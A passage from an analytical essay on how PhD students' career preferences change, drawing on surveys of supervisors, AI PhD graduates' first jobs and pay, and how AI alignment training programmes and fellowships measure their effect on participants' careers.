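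Leong and colleagues analysed what the same students wrote about discussing non-academic jobs with their supervisors. Of 176 students, 68% were comfortable doing so, but 35% mentioned at least one concern. The most common concerns were disappointing the supervisor (22 students) and getting little useful help (21). Another 16 said their supervisor looked down on such jobs. One of them described the supervisor as "very open in his dislike for the private sector", so that student had probably judged the supervisor's view correctly.

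Seven students feared consequences such as losing their supervisor's attention. Their fear isn't unreasonable, since 28 of 260 professors said they would put less emphasis on theory or publications with a student heading for industry. A student who wants to keep both academic and industry careers open therefore has some reason not to mention an interest in industry.

### Telling students what supervisors want

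Leong and colleagues then tested whether students would answer differently if they knew more about professors' views. They randomly assigned 200 other PhD students to see one of two charts first. One chart showed that 84% of professors preferred research-focused faculty careers for their students. The other showed what professors wanted for a particular student (44% research, 38% industry and 17% teaching), which was close to what students themselves wanted. Students rated how comfortable they would be discussing each career and how desirable they found it. They then saw both charts and rated their comfort again.

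Students were slightly more comfortable discussing industry after the chart about a particular student, at 6.99 out of 10 compared with 6.73. The difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a typical student would hardly notice it.

The desirability ratings are more relevant to whether supervisors shape preferences:

| Career | Average rating after the "84% research" chart | Average rating after the "particular student" chart | Difference, with 95% range |
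|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7.92 | 7.50 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.3) |
| Research-focused faculty post | 6.23 | 6.25 | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) |
| Teaching-focused faculty post | 4.28 | 5.73 | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.3) |

The ranges are approximate, calculated from the group sizes and standard deviations that Leong and colleagues report. Learning that professors accept industry careers made industry more attractive by at most about a third of a point, if at all, but it did make teaching more attractive. Leong and colleagues suggest that students had seen teaching as a fallback for people who failed to get a research post, and that professors' support made it seem a more reasonable choice.

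The teaching result is some of the best evidence that supervisors' approval can change a preference, because the chart each student saw first was chosen at random. But students gave their ratings straight after seeing a chart, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. The first chart's 84% also matches what professors themselves had said about an ideal student, although Leong and colleagues describe the chart as showing students' perceptions. Both charts therefore gave broadly accurate information about professors, so the experiment didn't correct a mistaken belief.

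### What supervisors offered in 2025

More recent surveys suggest that few supervisors openly oppose careers outside academia, but that many can't say much about them. *Nature* surveyed 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries in May and June 2025. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) presents results for the 568 studying in the United States. The table compares these with Fawcett's figures for the 201 in the UK.

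| Students who agreed that their supervisor… | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| is open to them having a career outside academia | about 55% | 74% |
| has encouraged them to attend career training and events | 52% | 57% |
| makes time for frank conversations about their career | 42% | 58% |
| has useful advice for careers outside academia | 27% | 38% |

Only 10% of respondents in each country disagreed that their supervisor was open to them pursuing a non-academic career. In the UK, another 16% were unsure, perhaps because they had never discussed it. In the US, 48% of respondents spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor.

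Students can learn about non-academic careers from people other than their supervisor. Sherman and colleagues cite interviews with 104 chemistry PhD students, only about 29% of whom had learned about these careers from their current supervisor. The students relied mainly on fellow students who were already looking for jobs. If Omar's friends don't start looking until their final year, he may hear little about industry before then.

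The *Nature* survey does not suggest that limited advice keeps students from wanting to work outside academia. In the UK, 31% ranked industry first and 46% academia, compared with 24% and 52% across all countries. Powell notes that academia's share across all countries was up from 48% in 2022, so students worldwide were not clearly turning away from it, although different people answered each time.

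In *Nature*'s survey, 37% of students worldwide said they had become more likely to pursue an academic research career since starting the PhD, and 34% said they had become less likely. In the UK, the shares were 32% and 36%. These nearly equal shares seem to conflict with the US panel, in which far more students lost interest than gained it, but the *Nature* survey measured intentions rather than preferences and relied on students' memories.

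### Helpful advice and interest in academia

Unlike these surveys, the neuroscience survey described earlier compared students' experiences with changes in their preferences, though it relied on memory. It covered 1,479 people who had finished their PhDs in 2008 or later and had contact with one US government funder, usually by applying for a grant. They recalled their career interests and rated many aspects of their training.

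The researchers tried to predict PhD students' interest in academic research at the end of the PhD. Interest at the start accounted for 17.4% of the variation. How helpful students had found their supervisor's career advice accounted for another 4.5%, and no other single experience reached the researchers' threshold of 1%. On these figures, a student who found the advice one standard deviation more helpful than average would have ended the PhD with interest about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than otherwise expected.

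The link is modest but stronger than for anything else the survey covered, including whether people felt they belonged in their lab or department. Sherman and colleagues had found that students who preferred research careers felt a stronger sense of belonging (5.1 on a seven-point scale) than those who preferred non-academic jobs (4.6) or teaching (4.3). The neuroscience results make it less likely that belonging is a major cause of changing preferences. A student may instead feel less at home in her department because she has already decided to leave academia.

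The same could be true of helpful advice. Professors know most about how to become a professor, so a student who still wants that career will find their advice more useful than a student who wants to write about science will. Also, the lowest point on the scale was "no guidance provided", so a student who had lost interest in academia and stopped asking for advice would have chosen that rating even if her supervisor would have given her good advice if asked.

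Women in the survey recalled a steeper fall in interest in academic research than men did, and they rated their relationships with their supervisors lower. Worse supervision might explain part of the steeper fall, though there was almost no such difference between men and women in the panel.

### Students who choose like-minded supervisors

Even if researchers recorded supervisors' views directly, a match between those views and students' preferences might arise because students chose supervisors who shared their preferences. Suppose 200 students join a department, half keen on industry and half on academia, and some of the supervisors have company ties. Whoever supervises them, 60% of the industry-minded students and 20% of the academia-minded ones go into industry. If industry-minded students are more likely to choose supervisors with company ties, those supervisors' students will go into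 industry at a higher rate, even though the supervisors have no effect.

| | Supervisor with company ties | Other supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Keen on industry at the start | 80 students, of whom 48 go into industry | 20 students, of whom 12 go into industry |
| Keen on academia at the start | 20 students, of whom 4 go into industry | 80 students, of whom 16 go into industry |
| Share going into industry | 52% | 28% |

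Supervisors with company ties have no influence in this example, yet the share of students going into industry is 24 points higher among their students than among other supervisors' students. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to students whose choice of supervisor was less likely. An academia-minded student had a one-in-five chance of choosing a supervisor with company ties, so each one who did counts five times. An industry-minded student had a four-in-five chance, so each one who did counts 1.25 times. After weighting, both groups of supervisors have as many academia-minded students as industry-minded ones, and 40% of the students in each group go into industry.

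The weights work only if researchers know everything that affected both the choice of supervisor and the later career. If nobody had asked these students about their early preferences, the false 24-point effect would have remained.

In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017) used weights of this kind to study whether academic biomedical scientists pick up their advisers' interest in commercial work. They argue that people choose each other for a few qualities relevant to the work and are then exposed to attitudes they had not considered when choosing. A student might choose a supervisor for her research on cell division and only later discover that the supervisor patents most of her results.

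They also used an instrumental variable, something that affects which adviser a scientist ends up with but has no other connection to whether the scientist patents. If it really has no other connection, the differences in patenting that follow from it cannot be due to scientists choosing like-minded advisers. They concluded from both methods and qualitative evidence that advisers pass on their habit of patenting.

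This is stronger evidence of influence than a correlation between advisers and students. But professors who patent are still academics, so the study shows that advisers can affect how academics work but doesn't show whether they affect students' desire to become academics. Young scientists may also have learned how to file a patent without becoming more interested in commercial work.

Randomly assigning mentors removes the problem that students choose their own. *Social Influence in Career Choice*, by Eesley and Wang, reports a field experiment in which students in an entrepreneurship class were randomly assigned a mentor who either was or was not an entrepreneur. Those with an entrepreneur were more likely to go on to an entrepreneurial career, especially if their parents were not entrepreneurs. We would expect this if mentors matter most to students who have had little chance to see the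 career up close. However, these students had already chosen to take a class on entrepreneurship, so the result may not apply to the many PhD students who have never considered careers outside academia in any detail.

### Internships and career programmes

If students form preferences by trying things, an internship should affect those preferences more than a conversation with a supervisor. Fawcett describes a scheme in which PhD students funded by the UK's Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council must spend three months on a placement, which can be outside academia. In an evaluation, 80% of 734 students said the placement had helped them develop a skill valuable for completing the PhD. This is encouraging for supervisors who worry about losing three months of work, but it doesn't show whether students wanted a different career afterwards.

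The US National Institutes of Health created the Broadening Experiences in Scientific Training (BEST) initiative to prepare biomedical researchers for a wider range of careers. Measuring the effect of such a programme is difficult if students choose whether to take part. Students who sign up for a workshop on industry careers are probably already considering leaving academia, so they would be more likely than other students to leave even if the workshop had no effect.

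Compulsory placements avoid part of this problem, because keen and reluctant students all have to go. Universities could make them more informative by randomly assigning students to the second or third year and asking everyone how attractive they found each career just before the later group left. Any average difference between the groups beyond chance would be an effect of the placement. Researchers should also look at how much individual ratings changed, since three months in a company might win one student over and put another off, leaving the average unchanged.

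## How far the evidence applies to machine learning students

Most of the students in the studies so far were biologists, chemists, physicists or engineers. Machine learning belongs mostly to computer science, where companies hire many PhDs as researchers and relatively few graduates do a postdoc first. Machine learning students could therefore lose interest in academia more or less often than chemists do, and for different reasons.

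### Computing students in two panels

Roach and Sauermann's 2010–2013 panel included 87 computer scientists. Early in the PhD, 80% of them were interested in an academic career, the same share as in the whole panel. Three years later, 65% were still interested, 15% had lost interest, and 8% had gained it.

That 15% is about 13 people, or 19% of the roughly 70 computer scientists who started out interested. In the other fields combined, 32% of those who started out interested lost interest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty, so computer scientists probably did lose interest less often, although comparing five fields makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. The sample is also too small to estimate the 19% precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%. About 7 computer scientists gained interest, so the net loss was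 only about 6 people, which could easily be due to chance.

Citizenship may explain part of the difference. Foreign students in the panel lost interest less often than US citizens, and they make up an unusually large share of computing students. In 2012, 51% of new US computing PhDs held temporary visas, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). If half of the 87 were foreign, compared with a quarter of the whole panel, we would expect citizenship alone to lower the share losing interest by two or three points. By 2024, temporary visa holders earned 61% of computer and information science doctorates, according to NCSES.

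A later panel shows a clearer decline. The Computing Research Association's *Are Ph.D. Students Losing Interest in Faculty Positions at Research Universities?* (2018) reports how 177 US computing PhD students rated their interest in four careers in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their average interest in a tenured post at a research university fell steadily. Their average interest in industry research fell in 2015 and rose in 2016. The averages cannot show whether many students lost a little interest or a few lost a lot.

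A shortage of faculty posts probably does not explain this decline. Computer science departments expected to grow by 13% in two years, and many could not find enough people to hire. In 2017, 12% of faculty searches at PhD-granting institutions failed completely, and another 37% ended with fewer hires than planned. Competition for posts at the best-known departments may still have been fierce, but the odds of getting a faculty post were better than in chemistry.

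In 2015 the Computing Research Association also asked a larger group of 1,335 PhD students about their interest in computing careers. Industry research came first and tenure-track posts at research universities second, according to its *Ph.D. Students' Interest in Computing Career Options* (2016). Industry research was therefore already the most popular option before the largest rises in AI pay.

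None of these surveys separates machine learning from the rest of computing. Inside Higher Ed reported that in one year 28% of new North American computing PhDs had specialised in machine learning or AI. The other graduates may have wanted quite different jobs.

### What AI graduates wanted in 2019

In *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI graduates specifically. Between November 2019 and January 2020, they contacted 2,325 people who had written AI-related dissertations at top US programmes between 2014 and 2018, and 254 completed the survey.

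When respondents were asked to recall up to three careers that had most interested them at the start of the PhD, 80% chose US academia and 60% chose the US private sector. The first figure matches the panel's 80%, but this is weak evidence because the answers relied on memory. At the time of the survey, 75% said they would consider a future job in academia and 68% a job at a large company. Most evidently didn't see the two as mutually exclusive.

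Between 64% and 70% of the graduates called each of these job features extremely important: growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and freedom to pursue their own research interests. About half said the same of salary. They most liked the colleagues, technical challenges and research freedom in academic jobs, and found only the pay unattractive. In large companies, they most liked the pay and computing resources. Averaged over all the features, they rated academia slightly higher.

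When choosing their first job after the PhD, 61% of the foreign graduates working in the United States counted salary among their five main considerations, compared with 41% of US citizens. Among the foreign graduates, 44% also named immigration, which could lead someone to choose an employer for reasons unrelated to the work.

The survey probably overstates academia's appeal. Just over half of the respondents worked in academia and 38% in the private sector. But based on counts for the United States and Canada in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, about two-thirds of new AI PhDs from 2014 to 2018 went into industry. Academics usually have public email addresses, so they may have been easier to reach. Aiken and colleagues also found that people were most likely to consider jobs in the sector where they already worked.

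These answers are seven years old, and pay at the top of the field has changed a great deal since. In 2025 the National Academies still considered it unclear how rising industry pay affects computing PhDs' career preferences.

### Researchers who moved to industry

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked published papers to US employment records to track where 42,000 AI researchers worked between 2001 and 2021. They did not ask the researchers where they wanted to work. The share working in industry, defined as any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

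Pay rose fastest for the highest earners. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1% of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the threshold in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million a year. Few PhD students will choose between salaries at that level. Across all AI researchers in 2011–2021, men earned about $158,000 on average in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in academia. The academic averages include some PhD students, which makes the gap between industry and academia look larger than it was for qualified researchers.

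Younger researchers accounted for much of the movement from academia to industry. About 4.4% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2010, and 6.6% did in 2021. After 2017, the growth came from moves to large, established firms. That year, researchers at Google's parent company published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Transformers improved with amounts of data and computing power that few universities could afford.

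Some of these young people may never have wanted an academic career. Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher from their first paper, and many PhD students are on a university payroll. A student who publishes a paper, graduates and joins Google can therefore appear in the data as an academic leaving for industry, even if she had planned to work in industry since her first year.

Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who moved to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers than we would otherwise expect and obtaining more than six times as many patents. Their earnings were 63% higher.

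People who moved may have published less because their employers wanted secrecy, or because those who never cared much about publishing were the most likely to move, rather than because they had stopped caring about it. The comparison adjusts for how much people had published before moving, but not for what they wanted from work. About 70% of those who left academia remained in industry over the next five years, so a fair number probably went back.

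Women in this field moved towards industry less than men did. Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in academia over the two decades, but only from 19% to 23% in industry. *Why do women pursue a PhD in Computer Science?* (2025) reports that female students are less likely than male students to think industry offers better jobs and more flexible careers. These different preferences could explain some of the pattern, but so could the way companies hire.

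The study's data on researchers' sectors end in 2019, and its data on pay end in 2021. Its publishing comparison uses only moves made between 2004 and 2018. The study therefore doesn't cover the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

### Where new AI PhDs go

More recent counts of new graduates do not show a continuing move away from academia. Stanford HAI takes these counts from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends every year to PhD-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada. The percentages leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in another kind of position.

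| First job of new AI PhDs | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 162 (68%) | 280 (77%) | 278 (72%) | 288 (65%) |
| Academia | 73 (31%) | 79 (22%) | 103 (27%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) | 7 (2%) | 9 (2%) |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number going into academia nearly doubled, while the number going into industry hardly changed. (The AI Index's list of highlights states that industry's *share* stayed flat, but the chart shows that it was the number.)

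As in other fields, these shifts were probably too quick to reflect changing preferences, and hiring is a simpler explanation. The National Academies note that many universities froze hiring in 2020 and 2021 while technology companies expanded, so some computing PhDs who would have become professors may have gone into industry. If companies then wanted roughly 280 new AI PhDs a year while universities were producing more of them, the extra graduates had to go elsewhere, whatever they preferred.

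The newest figures, in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, cover PhDs in all computing fields who graduated in the 2024–25 academic year. Of those whose first job was known, 61.7% went into industry and 32.2% into academia. Among departments that reported every year, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024 and then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Some of that swing may not be real, since departments did not know what 28% of their 2025 graduates did next.

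Computing resources can also change where people work without changing what they want. A student who wants to study very large models may join a company because her university can't afford the hardware, just as a higher salary moved Jonas in the earlier example. The graduates in Aiken and colleagues' study ranked access to computing and data near the bottom of their list in 2019, but many might answer differently now.

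The typical pay gap between industry and academia is smaller than the gaps reported in headlines. According to the National Academies, the median salary for new computing PhDs in 2023 was $170,000 in industry, $130,000 in government and $110,000 in academia. The academic figure covers nine months, and an academic who earned at the same rate all summer would make about $147,000. The gap between industry and academia was therefore between $23,000 and $60,000 a year, depending on summer earnings.

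*AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported high six-figure and even seven-figure offers to new PhD graduates in AI. The National Academies regard salaries of $500,000 or more as outliers. A student who has read only about the outliers may rate academia lower because she overestimates the pay she would give up.

### Fewer postdocs

In 2024, 26% of new computer and information science PhDs with definite plans were taking a postdoc, compared with 56% in the physical sciences and nearly two-thirds in biology, according to NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of research doctorate recipients with definite commitments*. The Computing Research Association tells students that most jobs do not require a postdoc.

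Some computer scientists can skip the postdoc, which weakens one reason for students to plan, as Nadia did, on leaving a career they still like. Based on the National Academies' percentages for 2023, about 175 of 2,037 new computing PhDs, or 9%, were going straight into a tenure-track post. In chemistry, only about 5% got a tenure-track post at a research university within several years of graduating. The computing figure includes posts at teaching-focused universities but leaves out people who became professors after a postdoc.

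First jobs are also a better guide to careers in machine learning than in biology, because machine learning graduates are less likely to take postdocs and more likely to start in jobs they could keep. Most biologists are still in training in their first jobs, so it is hard to tell from those jobs where they will end up.

But the difference has been shrinking. The postdoc share in computer and information science was 20% in 2019. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of the field's PhD graduates with a definite job other than a postdoc fell from 62% to 56.5%, according to the National Academies and NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. So some of the new postdocs may have wanted a permanent job and not found one.

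### Basic research inside companies

In the US panel, students who lost interest in basic research tended to lose interest in academia too. We should expect a weaker link in machine learning, because students can also do basic research at a company, such as the one that developed the transformer. A machine learning student who leaves academia may be as interested in basic research as one who stays, so leaving is weak evidence that she has lost that interest.

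Companies do not offer everything that students with a taste for science want. Although most AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, industry produced only 32% of AI papers, according to Akcigit and colleagues. A student who cares about publishing and recognition gives up more by leaving academia than one who mainly enjoys hard problems.

Companies may also offer a narrower choice of topics. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Sternlicht that university laboratories are among the few places looking for alternatives to large language models. Someone who wants to pursue an unfashionable idea may still need a university, even if companies do a lot of basic research.

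Some people work in academia and industry at the same time. The share of AI researchers in academia who held more than one job was 9.9% before 2017 and 11.5% in 2017–2021. Akcigit and colleagues think they missed many others who worked as consultants. Bari believes that joint arrangements between companies and universities have become rarer since then because companies now pay for full-time commitment. Other professors whom Sternlicht interviewed had seen no change. If such posts are disappearing, students who would have liked to do both kinds of work have to pick one, and a survey might record that as a change in preference.

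### Internships and early departures

Many machine learning students spend a summer at a company during the PhD, where they can see its researchers' daily work. A chemistry student may have to guess at this from a supervisor's remarks. Employers also contact machine learning students directly. Most of the graduates in Aiken and colleagues' survey had been approached by a recruiter about a job in a company, in academia or both, but fewer than one in five had been approached about a government or non-profit job.

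Internships could make students' views of industry more accurate without making them more favourable. In the Computing Research Association's panel, interest in industry research fell in one year and rose in the next, which might reflect good and bad summer internships. However, the association did not compare students who had done internships with those who hadn't. Even a difference between those groups might not be due to the internships, because students who already liked industry were probably more likely to apply.

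The head of computer science at the University of Chicago told Sternlicht about a star student with no professional experience who left the PhD for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. This one case doesn't show how common such departures are.

If many students leave for companies before finishing their PhDs, surveys of students near graduation will miss many of those who lost interest in academia. Suppose 80 new students are interested in academia, 20 of them lose interest, and half of those 20 leave for companies before the second survey. The survey would reach 70 of the original 80, of whom 10 had lost interest, so researchers would report a loss of 14% when the true figure was 25%. The US panel left out people who had quit, which could be one reason its computer scientists seemed so loyal to academia, although AI pay was much lower in 2013.

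### Plans during rapid AI progress

AI changes quickly relative to the length of a PhD. According to the National Academies, the median computer and information science PhD who graduated in 2023 took seven years from the start of graduate school. A student who started in 2025 might therefore graduate in 2032. If she expects AI to do much of a junior researcher's work by then, she may decide to take a job now. She might instead stay because she thinks a tenured post will be safer than a company job.

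There is little sign in the application figures that prospective students are losing interest in the degree. According to the Computing Research Association, at departments that reported every year, international applications to computing PhD programmes rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. The number of applicants has probably risen by less, since each person may be applying to more places. New enrolments in computer science PhDs nevertheless fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. With so many applications, a shortage of funded places or visa problems seems a likelier cause than a lack of interest, but the cause can't be determined from the enrolment figures.

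These figures also don't show which careers the applicants have in mind. Students in the US panel rated a professor's job in 2010 and again in 2013, and the job changed fairly little in between. A machine learning student who rates academia lower in 2028 than in 2025 may be rating a different job, in which AI systems run most of the experiments and she spends her time checking their results. As with the funding cuts, researchers could separate this from a change in taste by asking about a specific post, this time stating how much of the work AI does.

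## What programmes that draw students into alignment research have recorded

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A machine learning student can come to it by several routes. A course or student group gives her information about the field, while a mentored research programme or an internship lets her try the work. A PhD fellowship funds her directly, so she can choose the topic even if her supervisor's grants don't cover it. A grant to her supervisor changes what the lab works on, possibly before she has considered alignment.

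The organisations that run these programmes mostly report the share of participants who later work in the field, which can be as high as 80%. But most participants applied because they were already interested, so many might have ended up in the field anyway.

### A course that recorded earlier plans

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, a broader field that includes alignment research. In 2022 it offered places on an introductory alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, BlueDot used an alumni survey and online profiles to find that 123, just over a third of the participants, were working on it more or less full-time.

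BlueDot checked the career plans that the 105 had described when they applied. It found that 85 had already hoped to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting into the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By BlueDot's own estimate, at most about 6% of all participants entered the field because of the course. The course cost roughly £440 a student, which comes to about £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

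The figure of 20 could be too high, because public interest in AI grew a great deal after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and may have drawn in some of the 20 without the course. It could also be too low, because some of the 85 may have needed the course to act on a preference they already had. People often don't carry out tentative plans. Most of the German scientists who intended to leave for industry, for example, had not left three and a half years later.

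The 2022 results may also be a poor guide to BlueDot's current courses. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports that more than 10,000 people have been trained since 2022 and that "100s" now work on making AI go well. Even 900 would be at most 9% of those trained. Many of them finished recently, and a larger intake probably includes more people who are merely curious, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the teaching got worse.

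People can also take an alignment course before starting a PhD. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that most of the 61 participants in one such course planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, but many mentioned applying for, starting or finishing a PhD or another degree.

### Trying the work with a mentor

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) pairs participants with experienced researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. It offers them housing, $1,250 a week and money for computing, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. More than 80% of participants continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has trained 527 researchers since late 2021 and reports that 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

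According to a notice that MATS sent to a mailing list, the 80% covers only people who finished before 2025. The figure also includes some participants who work on governance or computer security rather than alignment research in the narrow sense.

MATS published a 2024 survey of its first four cohorts, the last of which finished in 2023. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on the related problem of controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Some of the independent researchers may have wanted a steady job and not found one. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants.

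Only 72 people answered, 46% of those eligible. If none of the others had been working in the field, the true share working in it would have been 36% instead of 78%. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

Christopher Clay avoided non-response by looking up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he too estimates that about 80% are still in AI safety. This is only a rough check, because he worked quickly and without a fixed definition of who counted as still in the field. About a fifth had done more than one fellowship, so adding up different programmes' successes would count some people twice.

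MATS reports that 48% of the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 cohort were studying for a bachelor's degree, a master's or a PhD, and 10% already had a PhD. It does not report separately how many participants were PhD students, but they made up less than half of that cohort, and perhaps much less.

Alumni comments in the 2024 survey show that MATS can affect a PhD in different ways. One student had returned to Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another was about to pause a PhD to join the AI company Anthropic. A third said that taking time away for unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. The first two count equally as successes for MATS, although only the first was staying in academia.

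Other participants start graduate school afterwards. One respondent was in their first year at Oxford, continuing research that had developed from their work at MATS.

Trying the work can also put people off. One alumnus described the experience as slightly negative and left feeling out of place in the field. As with other internships, an average could hide such cases.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni what the programme had done for them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). All of these make a career easier to get, even for someone who wants it no more than before, so MATS may do more for people's job prospects than for their preferences. There are exceptions, such as an alumnus in the 2024 survey who would probably not have gone into technical research without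 MATS.

Anthropic runs a similar programme, a fellowship that began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and fellows now spend four months on a project with a mentor from the company. In its latest call for applications, Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

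Applicants don't need a PhD, and Anthropic's figures don't separate PhD students from other fellows. The fellowship also lets Anthropic assess students as potential hires while they learn what working there is like, so the 35% includes people whom Anthropic might have hired without the fellowship.

### Paying for the PhD

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, funds whole PhDs. According to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows receive five years of tuition and fees, $10,000 for research expenses and, in the United States, the UK and Canada, $40,000 a year to live on. Their research must concern how AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction and how to prevent one. This topic overlaps heavily with alignment research.

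The institute names 17 fellows, eight in the class of 2022 and two or three in each class since. Applicants must already plan to do this kind of research, or be PhD students who lack funding for it. The fellowship is therefore very unlikely to create an interest in the research, but it might help a student keep that interest when their supervisor has money only for something else.

It is too early to tell what most fellows will do after the fellowship, because the class of 2022 has five years of funding, which runs until about 2027. The institute lists papers by several fellows. One member of the 2022 class, Zhijing Jin, is already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Another, Johannes Treutlein, took part in MATS in summer 2022 before starting a PhD at Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS. He was interested in alignment before his PhD began,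 and both programmes can count him as an alumnus.

The institute also tries to influence where fellows work. Under its current terms, fellows agree to donate half their gross pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship, even on a safety team. The terms cover companies that the institute believes are racing to build human-level or more capable AI without pushing for strong binding regulation. It counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them.

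A $300,000 offer from such a company would then leave a fellow with $150,000 before tax. Like Jonas in the earlier example, she might choose another job because the pay had changed, even if she liked the work as much as before. The pledge may also discourage students who expect to join one of these companies from applying. Fellows could then end up in academia more often than other students even if the pledge changed nobody's plans.

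The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme. Demand for such funding seems strong in at least one part of the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than the year before, for 14 places.

### Paying the supervisor

A student may also meet alignment research because her supervisor gets a grant for it. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* set out plans to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025. The funder, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited experts as well as people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Its grants ranged from credits for using AI models to money for starting a research organisation. The UK government's AI Security Institute offers academics and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 a project,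 but only for research that would not otherwise happen. Without that condition, a professor might get a grant by describing existing work in new terms, and students in the lab would notice no difference.

Such grants could reach students who would never apply to MATS. A student might join a lab to work on image recognition, and a year later her supervisor might win a grant to study how language models deceive users. If she comes to like alignment research, her earlier interest is a less likely explanation, because she did not choose the topic. Researchers could learn a lot by following students in such labs, but neither funder appears to have published what those students went on to do.

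Students can influence supervisors too. One MATS alumnus had got more people at their university interested in alignment research, and their adviser was going to teach a course on AI safety the next semester.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 students take part in a programme and 80 of them later do alignment work. If 75 would have done so anyway, the programme raised the share by 5 percentage points. If 60 would have, it raised the share by 20 points, and if 30 would have, by 50. The programme would report 80% in all three cases.

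Even the 20 extra students may not all have changed their preferences. Perhaps 5 had never considered alignment research, while the other 15 had wanted to do it for years but lacked the skills or contacts. Only those 5 would be evidence that the programme changed what students want, though an employer would value all 20 equally.

Programmes usually estimate their effect by asking participants what would have happened otherwise. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reports these two very different answers as one figure. Participants may know what they had planned to do, but they can only guess whether another programme would have accepted them. Of the winter 2023–24 cohort, 24% might otherwise have spent that winter doing alignment research on their own, and 21% might have worked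 at a technology company outside the field.

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but people also differ in ability and contacts, and someone might give up the stipend ($4,800 a month in summer 2023) because they saw no other way in. MATS also asked about the stipend after the programme, when alumni knew how well it had gone.

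Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have entered the field eventually. On this view, a programme can help even the 60 students in the example who would have done alignment work anyway, if it gets them started a year earlier. The evidence for this is also self-reported. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

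If an employer hires a programme's participant but would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme has changed who does alignment research without increasing how much gets done.

### Applicants who narrowly missed a place

Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes, including MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and BlueDot's courses. None had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or other non-participants. Only two had published the response rate for the survey their results were based on. One programme, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In that assessment, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research warns that the camp draws people who are already interested in the field and may not have needed the camp to enter it.

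Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. If the programme's scores are imprecise, these applicants fall on one side or the other largely by luck, so the two groups should be similar in ability and interest. A later difference between the groups would then be mostly due to the programme. Researchers can often find the applicants' jobs online, so they need not rely on survey replies.

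MATS's data suggest that its selection is imprecise. MATS (2026) used participants' applications to predict how mentors would rate them, and explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. But the analysis covers only the people MATS admitted, and applications are probably more informative about differences across the whole applicant pool.

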